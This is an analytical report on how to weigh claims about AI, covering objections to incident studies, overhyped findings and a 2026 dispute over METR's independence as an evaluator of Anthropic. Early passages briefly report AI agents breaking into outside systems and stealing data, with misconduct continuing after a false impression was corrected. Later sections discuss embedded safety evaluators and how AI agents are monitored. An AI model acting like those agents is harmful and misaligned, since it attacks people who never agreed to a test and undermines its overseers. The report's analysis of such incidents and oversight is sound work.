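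Objections to the set-up were the most informative because they usually implied something researchers could check. If a misconfigured test was to blame for Mythos 5's conduct, correcting the model's false impression should have stopped it. Anthropic tried this, and the conduct mostly continued. AISI examined a similar explanation for its own agents' misbehavior. Mistakes in the instructions had made some runs look impossible to complete honestly, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Objections of this kind can also count against a dismissal, as when one exposed the flaw in AISLE's experiment with small models.

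Disputes about wording were useful when a word implied a factual claim. "Rogue" implies that an agent has its own goals, which investigators could look for. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, also made the good point to Straight Arrow that the word shifts blame from the company to the model. But rejecting the word doesn't make an incident less serious. Moody dislikes "rogue" as much as Newport does, and still thinks the incidents are grave.

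In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected other arguments about words from social media replies to the Hugging Face news. One person objected that a statistical system has no intent, and another that the model wasn't sentient and had merely learned from stories about hackers. Both could be right without contradicting anything OpenAI or Hugging Face had reported. As Newton says, a company whose data an AI system is stealing probably won't care whether the system is sentient.

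The strength of objections about relevance depended on which claim they were aimed at. Barnett and colleagues reasonably objected that harmful behavior was rare in ordinary use, because Yudkowsky and Soares were making a claim about AI in general. Anthropic likewise thinks its 2026 incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is much less reassuring for the people whose systems the agents attacked, none of whom had agreed to take part in a test, than for someone who uses Claude to write emails.

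## Overclaiming: findings that each camp accepted too quickly

Critics found real flaws in Anthropic's blackmail study partly because they had a reason to look for them. People look less hard at findings they like. Between November 2024 and October 2025, five such findings about AI spread widely, either with flaws that a simple check would have exposed or without the limits that the researchers had stated. Three suited skeptics of AI's abilities and two suited boosters. Five examples are too few to establish which camp does this more often, but they illustrate which checks people skipped.

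### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, fail completely at puzzles beyond a certain size. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

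One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 and ten take 1,023. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

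The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to about zero as the puzzles got larger, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. As the models approached that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. They did no better when the researchers gave them the method for solving the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" and acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow slice of reasoning. On social media, people dropped both qualifications. VentureBeat quotes Ruben Hassid, who makes an AI writing tool, declaring that Apple had "just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all". Gary Marcus's column in the Guardian ran under a headline about AIs that break down over "puzzles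 a child can do".

Nobody had checked whether children or adults could solve the puzzles under the same conditions as the models. A VentureBeat reporter asked the Apple researchers whether they had compared the models with people, but had received no reply when the article was published. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and many people would make a mistake writing them all down.

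River Crossing had a worse problem. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple's researchers had tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure. They could have caught this by writing a short program to search for a solution to each puzzle before giving it to a model.

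Critics also argued that the models had run out of space, which is right for very tall towers. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or roughly 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so lack of space can't explain why the models failed there.

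Shojaee and colleagues later revised their paper, dropping towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They called those river crossings "less suitable" for testing, but did not plainly admit that they had set impossible puzzles. They also gave a good answer to the argument about space, which was that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40, long before a model could have run out of room.

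The most useful evidence comes from *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When tested only on solvable river crossings, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which Apple's researchers had presented as an early failure. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor guide to a crossing's difficulty.

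The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, and the model still failed consistently at around eight disks. They ran each test only ten times and tested a different model than Apple did, but their results suggest that Apple was right about the Tower of Hanoi, though its critics were right about the other puzzle.

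### A rebuttal meant as a joke

Many boosters dismissed Apple's paper by relying on a rebuttal that Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, had intended as satire. Claude Opus wrote most of it and was originally listed as first author, under the name "C. Opus, Anthropic". Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as saying that a researcher told him people regularly submit papers of about this quality to conferences. Lawsen then realized that he had "messed up", because readers couldn't tell he was joking.

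VentureBeat covered the paper at length as a serious challenge to Apple. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, credited it to Anthropic in an article titled *Anthropic fires back*, which now carries a correction explaining that the lead author was an AI model and that Lawsen has called the exercise a joke.

In the paper's only experiment, Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they did this very well. VentureBeat reported that the change "eliminated the collapse entirely", but Lawsen had run too few trials for a firm conclusion. The program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to carry out the steps itself.

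"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" argued that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of output space. But the eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens per move, which is well within the models' limit. An early version of the paper seemed to avoid this problem by assuming that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up their space at about seven disks. After commenters objected that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the paper, and the limit rose to 12 or 13 disks. The corrected version argues instead that models stop before reaching the limit, which could explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move near the beginning.

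Marcus was delighted. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he called the rebuttal an "error-ridden joke", dismissed the objections as nitpicking and concluded that Apple still looked "basically correct". He was right about the errors, and he had already answered the argument about space elsewhere. But the rebuttal also pointed out that six pairs can't cross the river in a boat for three, which is true whether or not it was written as a joke. Marcus passed over this good argument, and boosters had accepted a bad one from the same paper because they liked its conclusion.

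### What 95% of companies were failing at

In August 2025, MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project at the MIT Media Lab, gave skeptics of AI's usefulness a new number to share. It reported that 95% of organizations were "getting zero return" from generative AI, despite investment of $30 billion to $40 billion. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, covered it for Fortune under a headline that 95% of companies' AI pilots, or small trials before wider use, were failing. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that investors had treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole and begun selling, although that wasn't quite what the research had found.

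The report is inconsistent about what the 95% is a percentage of and what counts as failing, both of which are obvious things to check. A passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) describes the successful 5% as "integrated AI pilots" that are "extracting millions in value". A pilot that saved a company $200,000 a year would not be in that 5%, even though its return would not be zero. The percentage in that passage is also of pilots, while the one in the summary is of organizations, and one organization can run many pilots.

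Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) looked for the source of the 95% failure figure and found that the report came closest to measuring failure in a chart about task-specific AI tools. In the chart, 80% of organizations had not tried a pilot and 20% had, including 5% that had put a tool into production. If those are the right figures, a quarter of the organizations that tried a pilot put a tool into production, and the failure rate was 75%.

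BigDATAwire adds that the report counted pilots without sustained profit gains as failures, even if they had brought some other benefit. It also cites the report's finding that companies got their tools into use about 67% of the time when they worked with an outside partner and 33% of the time when they built their own. A tool can be in use without raising profits, but these figures rule out the idea that 95% of pilots come to nothing.

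Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, called on the project to release its full data or retract the report. Many companies may well have struggled to profit from AI in 2025, since new technology often takes years to pay off, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how many did. The rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue since then shows that customers were willing to pay for AI, but not that they made money from it.

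### Developers who thought AI made them faster

METR's trial of software developers differs from the other cases because the researchers did careful work and stated its limits clearly. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

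The developers expected AI to save them time, and afterward they still thought it had. In fact they took 19% longer when they could use it. The table includes the results of METR's later experiment for comparison:

| | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
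| Developers' own estimate afterward | −20% | |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked knowledge that they had picked up over the years.

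Most of these explanations don't apply to someone starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were consistent with large speedups in such cases, and that better AI might speed up even the developers they had studied. Readers could therefore have avoided overclaiming most easily by checking who took part in the study.

METR (2025) explained in August that its researchers had considered building the main chart around the developers' mistaken estimates, because that finding was statistically stronger and more likely to apply elsewhere. They decided that this would play down a real result, so they led with the slowdown. Because they expected people to skip the context, they put as much of it as they could into the chart's title and subtitle.

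The result was also awkward for METR, which makes it hard to argue that METR found what it wanted to. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that people were unprepared, and METR had recently reported that AI could complete software tasks that take a person one to two hours.

The context still got lost. *Study on AI Coding Tools* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the journalist Thomas Claburn, who wrote that AI tools had not only hindered developers but "led them to hallucinate". It's a good joke about the mistaken estimates, but on its own the sentence could be about any developer using any AI tool.

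METR (February 2026) reported on a second experiment, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so the true speedup was likely larger than measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people.

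Readers misreported the second experiment in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", when it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. This may be an honest mistake, since METR had confusingly written of "a speedup of -18%".

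Boosters can find much bigger numbers in surveys. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. People can finish many more tasks without adding much value if the extra tasks weren't worth doing before.

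Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with all these numbers. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. They may have corrected for a real bias, or overcorrected.

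AI probably does make most developers faster now, but METR's experiments don't show by how much. The added speed may also cause problems. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents had all grown several times faster than their output.

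### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that became a favorite of AI boosters. It was about an AI tool at an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. If true, this would have been some of the best evidence so far that AI speeds up science.

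Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* lists the Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the publications that covered the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, and that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's leading economists, praised it. Acemoglu had just won a Nobel Prize.

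Acemoglu was known for predicting that AI would have only modest economic effects, so wishful thinking about AI is a poor explanation for his praise. He and Autor may have trusted a student in their own department. The paper also claimed that the scientists had become less satisfied with their work, which critics of AI could cite.

The first doubts came from a programmer with a degree in materials science who, according to ITC.ua, asked MIT professors how the AI tool worked and how it had increased innovation. The professors passed the questions on to the university, which investigated. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) announced that the paper should be "withdrawn from public discourse". The university had no confidence in the truth of the research, and asked both the site hosting the paper and the journal considering it to withdraw it. It did not publish the details,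 citing student privacy.

Journalists and economists had checked whether the paper was interesting and its statistics were sound, but that doesn't help if the data aren't real. It would have been better to confirm with the company that the experiment took place, or at least to ask a materials scientist whether the reported discoveries were plausible. Almost no one could contact the company because it was anonymous, and that should have made readers more cautious.

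The paper now provides no evidence either way about AI and science. A skeptic can't use its withdrawal to argue that AI doesn't help scientists discover materials. Readers who became more optimistic because of it should return to their earlier view, adjusted for what they have since learned elsewhere.

### Ten Erdős problems

A claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematics problems lasted only a few days. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the many problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Many of them remain unsolved. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" on the site, and he reported partial progress on another eleven. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had "all been open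 for decades", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized.

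Weil could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom what "open" meant or by reading the papers GPT-5 had found. Hassabis had an obvious interest in OpenAI's embarrassment, but nobody needed to rely on him, because Bloom ran the website and could explain his own label.

GPT-5 was still useful for searching the literature, an ability Bloom called "impressive enough" without the exaggeration. Finding papers on a problem can take a long time because they may use different terms or appear in obscure places. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI's most immediate use in mathematics was speeding up tedious work like this, not solving the hardest open problems.

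Some skeptics of AI's abilities went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had pointed to other people's papers, and Weil's post made the solutions sound like GPT-5's own work. Olson also took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier".

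### AI mathematics after the false alarm

That conclusion didn't follow. The blunder showed that people at OpenAI had announced a result without checking it. They could have done this whether or not their models were close to solving an open problem, so the blunder was almost no evidence either way.

Less than eleven months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

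On October 26, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Anthropic published its own refutation, whose central idea a Claude model had found without human input. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof that solves half of another million-dollar problem, on quantum Yang–Mills theory, and five outside experts accepted it in November. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared that month.

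A reader who had concluded from the October 2025 blunder that AI companies' claims about mathematics were hype would have been poorly prepared to judge these results. It was reasonable to trust OpenAI's announcements less after the blunder. But Weil's post had offered only his word that the problems were unsolved, whereas a computer-checked proof requires much less trust in the company that publishes it, because other people can run the check themselves.

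The better lesson from October 2025 was to ask separately whether a solution is correct and whether it is new. The solutions GPT-5 found were not new. Computers could check whether the 2026 proofs were correct, and it was unlikely that everyone had overlooked an existing solution to a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. An old paper is much easier to miss when one mathematician is keeping a long list of lesser-known problems.

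In 2026 it was still worth asking what came from earlier human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method for the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human research behind it. These complaints about credit are serious, but they don't make the proofs wrong.

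The 2026 results also refuted some broader claims from the argument over Apple's paper. In June 2025, Marcus approvingly quoted a software engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". That fairly described what GPT-5 did with the Erdős problems four months later, but it is no longer true of AI. Marcus can still point out that his doubts were about language models "on their own", whereas OpenAI used thousands of agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem. The finding that 2025 models made mistakes with eight disks also stands, because a system can be bad at long, repetitive tasks and still discover a proof.

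The later proofs don't excuse Weil's announcement either. Someone who believed it in October 2025 and concluded that AI would soon solve famous problems turned out to be right, but they based that conclusion on ten problems that people had already solved.

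## Conflicts of interest: the 2026 dispute over AI safety evaluators

In September 2026 a dispute broke out over METR, the nonprofit that ran the developer trial. Apple's puzzles and Anthropic's blackmail scenario had given critics a result to examine, but this dispute had very little to do with METR's results. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed that groups like METR work inside AI companies as outside evaluators. Critics said METR was too close to Anthropic for anyone to trust what it found there.

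### A resignation, a proposal and a backlash

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread on X on September 8. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by late September, and that one pollster's figures suggested AI had gained more importance for the public in a week than in the past year.

Within days Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and said Anthropic would give this access whether or not others did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar pledge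 on September 12 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

The backlash was just as quick. In a post about a New York Post story, Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, called METR a "far-left" outfit whose roster included Amodei's old housemate and the housemate's wife. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likened AI safety groups to a "censorship industry" and brought up the support of METR's chief executive for open borders. Donald Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members and donors support work on AI risk.)

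### The case against METR

The critics had better arguments than the sensational one about the housemate. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, made several of them in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) and answered the title's question "No" in the subtitle.

Gyges starts with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant can't audit a company run by people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if held to that standard.

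METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to pay for. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor over an unfavorable report, but METR's staff know that Anthropic could end its arrangement with them. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees, against Anthropic's thousands, and doubts that more than a handful of them work on evaluating models.

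Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), argued that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders would lose their money if the company failed. He said that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held Anthropic stock that had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. By his account, this stock is most of the foundation's portfolio, and the foundation is by far the biggest funder of METR and the groups around it.

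Bass also said that the same donors pay for the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI danger. In his account, the donors' money creates alarm about AI, the alarm creates demand for evaluators like METR, and Anthropic's rising share price pays for more of both. He called on Congress to investigate.

Later in the year, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman raised a more specific problem with the independence checklist that METR uses, which is published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the checklist covers only whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation. A member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that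 covered OpenAI, but that report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties as well. *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

### What the documents support

Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is false if he meant it literally. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, apart from the free tokens, and that it can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. The phrase fits Accenture better. Anthropic pays the consulting firm, another of its evaluators, but admits that pooled or government funding would be preferable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

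The indirect route exists but is narrower than Bass suggests. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes much of Moskovitz's money. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming independent in 2023. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where that money would end up, but admits having no proof.

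In August METR announced in its *Updates* about $71 million in new commitments over six months. RAND's $10 million, if included, is about a seventh of that. METR's partial list of donors includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures. METR would probably survive the loss of Moskovitz's money, which is hard to reconcile with Bass's picture of an organization that can't risk upsetting one shareholder.

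But Bass could have found links to other Anthropic investors on METR's own list. It includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested in it. They may have sold their shares since. METR's rule about donations would bar a $100 donation from a junior engineer at Anthropic, but as worded, it doesn't mention investors.

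Owning shares through a charity also creates a different interest from owning them personally. If Good Ventures' Anthropic shares double in value, the foundation can make more grants, but Moskovitz can't spend the gain on himself. People who hope for those grants still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well.

Gyges was right about the social ties and the tokens, which METR acknowledges, and about the access. The staffing point needs updating. METR now lists 27 technical staff, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of its internal tools (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Six people are too few to monitor everything a company of Anthropic's size does.

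The job talks are also on record, because METR disclosed them in its own report. METR deserves credit for that. The disclosure was a stronger safeguard than the checklist, because a reader who looked only at the box marked "No" would have missed the conflict.

### What METR told the public about Anthropic

A captured evaluator should go easy on the company, and METR had reviewed Anthropic's work several times, so its record provides a partial test.

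In May, four months before the backlash, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could fully automate that research. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, and that on this evidence alone METR would probably have disagreed. But after seeing later evidence, including results from its own tests, METR agreed that the risk was very low.

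Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that part of the report on October 20. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

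On November 5 METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, when a company would particularly dislike such a remark.

Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish, and the terms changed during the autumn:

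| METR's publication | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's benchmark scores, written answers and an interview, plus a few tests of its own | Review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
| October 20, on misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Veto publication or redact any part; it did neither |
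| November 5, on automated R&D (a review and a separate assessment) | A private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

The first of these was unpaid, and METR (2026) took the text from Anthropic's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model. For the second, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but changed no conclusions.

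A veto is hard to reconcile with the standards evaluators had proposed a month earlier in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed this open letter, asking that evaluators keep "full editorial control". Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, and expected the terms for later work to be different.

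The November terms were better in that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but they created a new problem because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers go faster, which is plausible but would also be a convenient reason to give. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so outsiders can't check the judgments behind the conclusion.

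METR's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that it approves whatever Anthropic writes. A critic can reply that criticizing a survey is easy, and that METR still agreed with Anthropic in May, October and November that the risk was low. That is a fair point about METR's conclusions, but the agreement could mean either that METR is holding back criticism or that the risk was low.

Working with METR has also exposed at least one embarrassing oversight at Anthropic. While gathering material for METR in August, the company found a set of test transcripts it had missed when it searched for cases of Claude breaking into outside systems, and they contained the fourth incident (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). METR didn't have to act as a strict regulator for this to happen, because a request for the files from outside the company was enough.

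### Who spread the attacks

Tyler Johnston asked whether the backlash was ordinary skepticism or an organized campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. All nine had been in use for a while and became much more common after Coxon resigned.

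Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it. The groups included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, all of which oppose strict regulation. His list also included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and funds some of this advocacy. Other active accounts had no known ties to the industry. These included the "Health Ranger" Mike Adams and a few people on the left who consider safety fears industry hype.

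This is useful evidence that people with money at stake were spreading the attacks, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. A thread with 173 million views would draw a burst of criticism on the same day whether or not anyone had organized it, so the timing barely helps establish coordination. Johnston also chose the accounts because they had promoted the attacks, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. To find out whether the pattern was unusual, he would have needed to examine the accounts that praised Coxon in the same way. He acknowledges that safety groups also have donors and communications staff.

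Johnston also has a side in this dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, so an industry campaign against safety groups is a finding he would welcome. That is a reason to check how he chose the accounts, but not to assume he invented the connections, most of which anyone can look up.

Even a perfect version of Johnston's analysis would not help METR much. Even if Andreessen Horowitz had paid for every repost of Gyges's article, METR's staff would still have worked in the same building as people from AI labs. Johnston writes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much" as their targets. He may be right, but then readers have reason to be careful with both sources.

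### Which facts should change a reader's mind

The critics disagree about which way METR's interests bias it. If its donors gain when Anthropic's shares rise, METR has a reason to be reassuring about Anthropic. If fear of AI brings in grants and creates work for evaluators, METR has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A reassuring finding about Anthropic is therefore less credible if the first suspicion is right and more credible if the second is.

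The earlier formula for biased sources can roughly quantify this. Suppose a reader thinks a model's risk is equally likely to be low or high, and METR is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Suppose also that an unreliable METR would ignore the truth and report what suited it nine times out of ten.

| What suits an unreliable METR | Belief that risk is low, after METR reports low risk | Belief that risk is high, after METR reports high risk |
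|---|---:|---:|
| Reassurance | 68% | 92% |
| Alarm | 92% | 68% |
| The reader can't tell which | 75% | 75% |

A report that goes against METR's supposed interest is stronger evidence, so nobody can use both suspicions at full strength to dismiss whatever METR publishes. Someone who can't decide between them should be at 75% in either case, well above the 50% they started with.

Bass's argument avoids this contradiction if METR gains both from alarm about AI in general and from reassurance about Anthropic in particular. METR would then call AI dangerous and Anthropic responsible. On that theory, readers should discount METR's general warnings and its praise of Anthropic, but take its criticism of Anthropic very seriously. Comparing similar METR reviews of different companies would test the theory much better than another diagram of donors. METR has found new weaknesses in both Anthropic's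 and OpenAI's systems for monitoring their AI agents, and in November OpenAI signed up METR as one of four outside assessors.

Control over publication should matter more than who the donors are. Suppose an honest evaluator would report low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 30% of the time when it is high. A favorable report has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the company blocks every unfavorable report and readers don't know which reviews are under way, they will see only favorable reports whether the risk is low or high, and the ratio falls to 1. Unpublished drug trials create the same problem. If readers know about a review in advance, its failure to appear is a warning, and a favorable report keeps its ratio of 3. A veto doesn't weaken the evidence from a critical review that is published, such as the one on October 20, because the company could have blocked it.

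Anthropic's power to end METR's access also pushes METR toward reassurance, and more directly than a donor's shares do, since Anthropic could cut it off the day after a bad report. Amodei's public pledge limits this pressure somewhat, because people would notice if METR suddenly left. The free tokens create a similar but probably weaker pressure, because they come from several companies and METR would not lose all of them by offending one.

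Job talks are more serious than a shared office, because the person in them stands to gain from pleasing the company. They should lower a reader's trust in that person's judgments, and in the whole assessment only to the extent that it relies on those judgments. A past job is harder to interpret. Cunningham might be loyal to OpenAI or resent it, and Coxon shows that former employees don't always speak well of a company. Ownership by a rival could bias an assessor against the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, readers should be a little more careful with Goodfire's criticism of OpenAI than with its praise.

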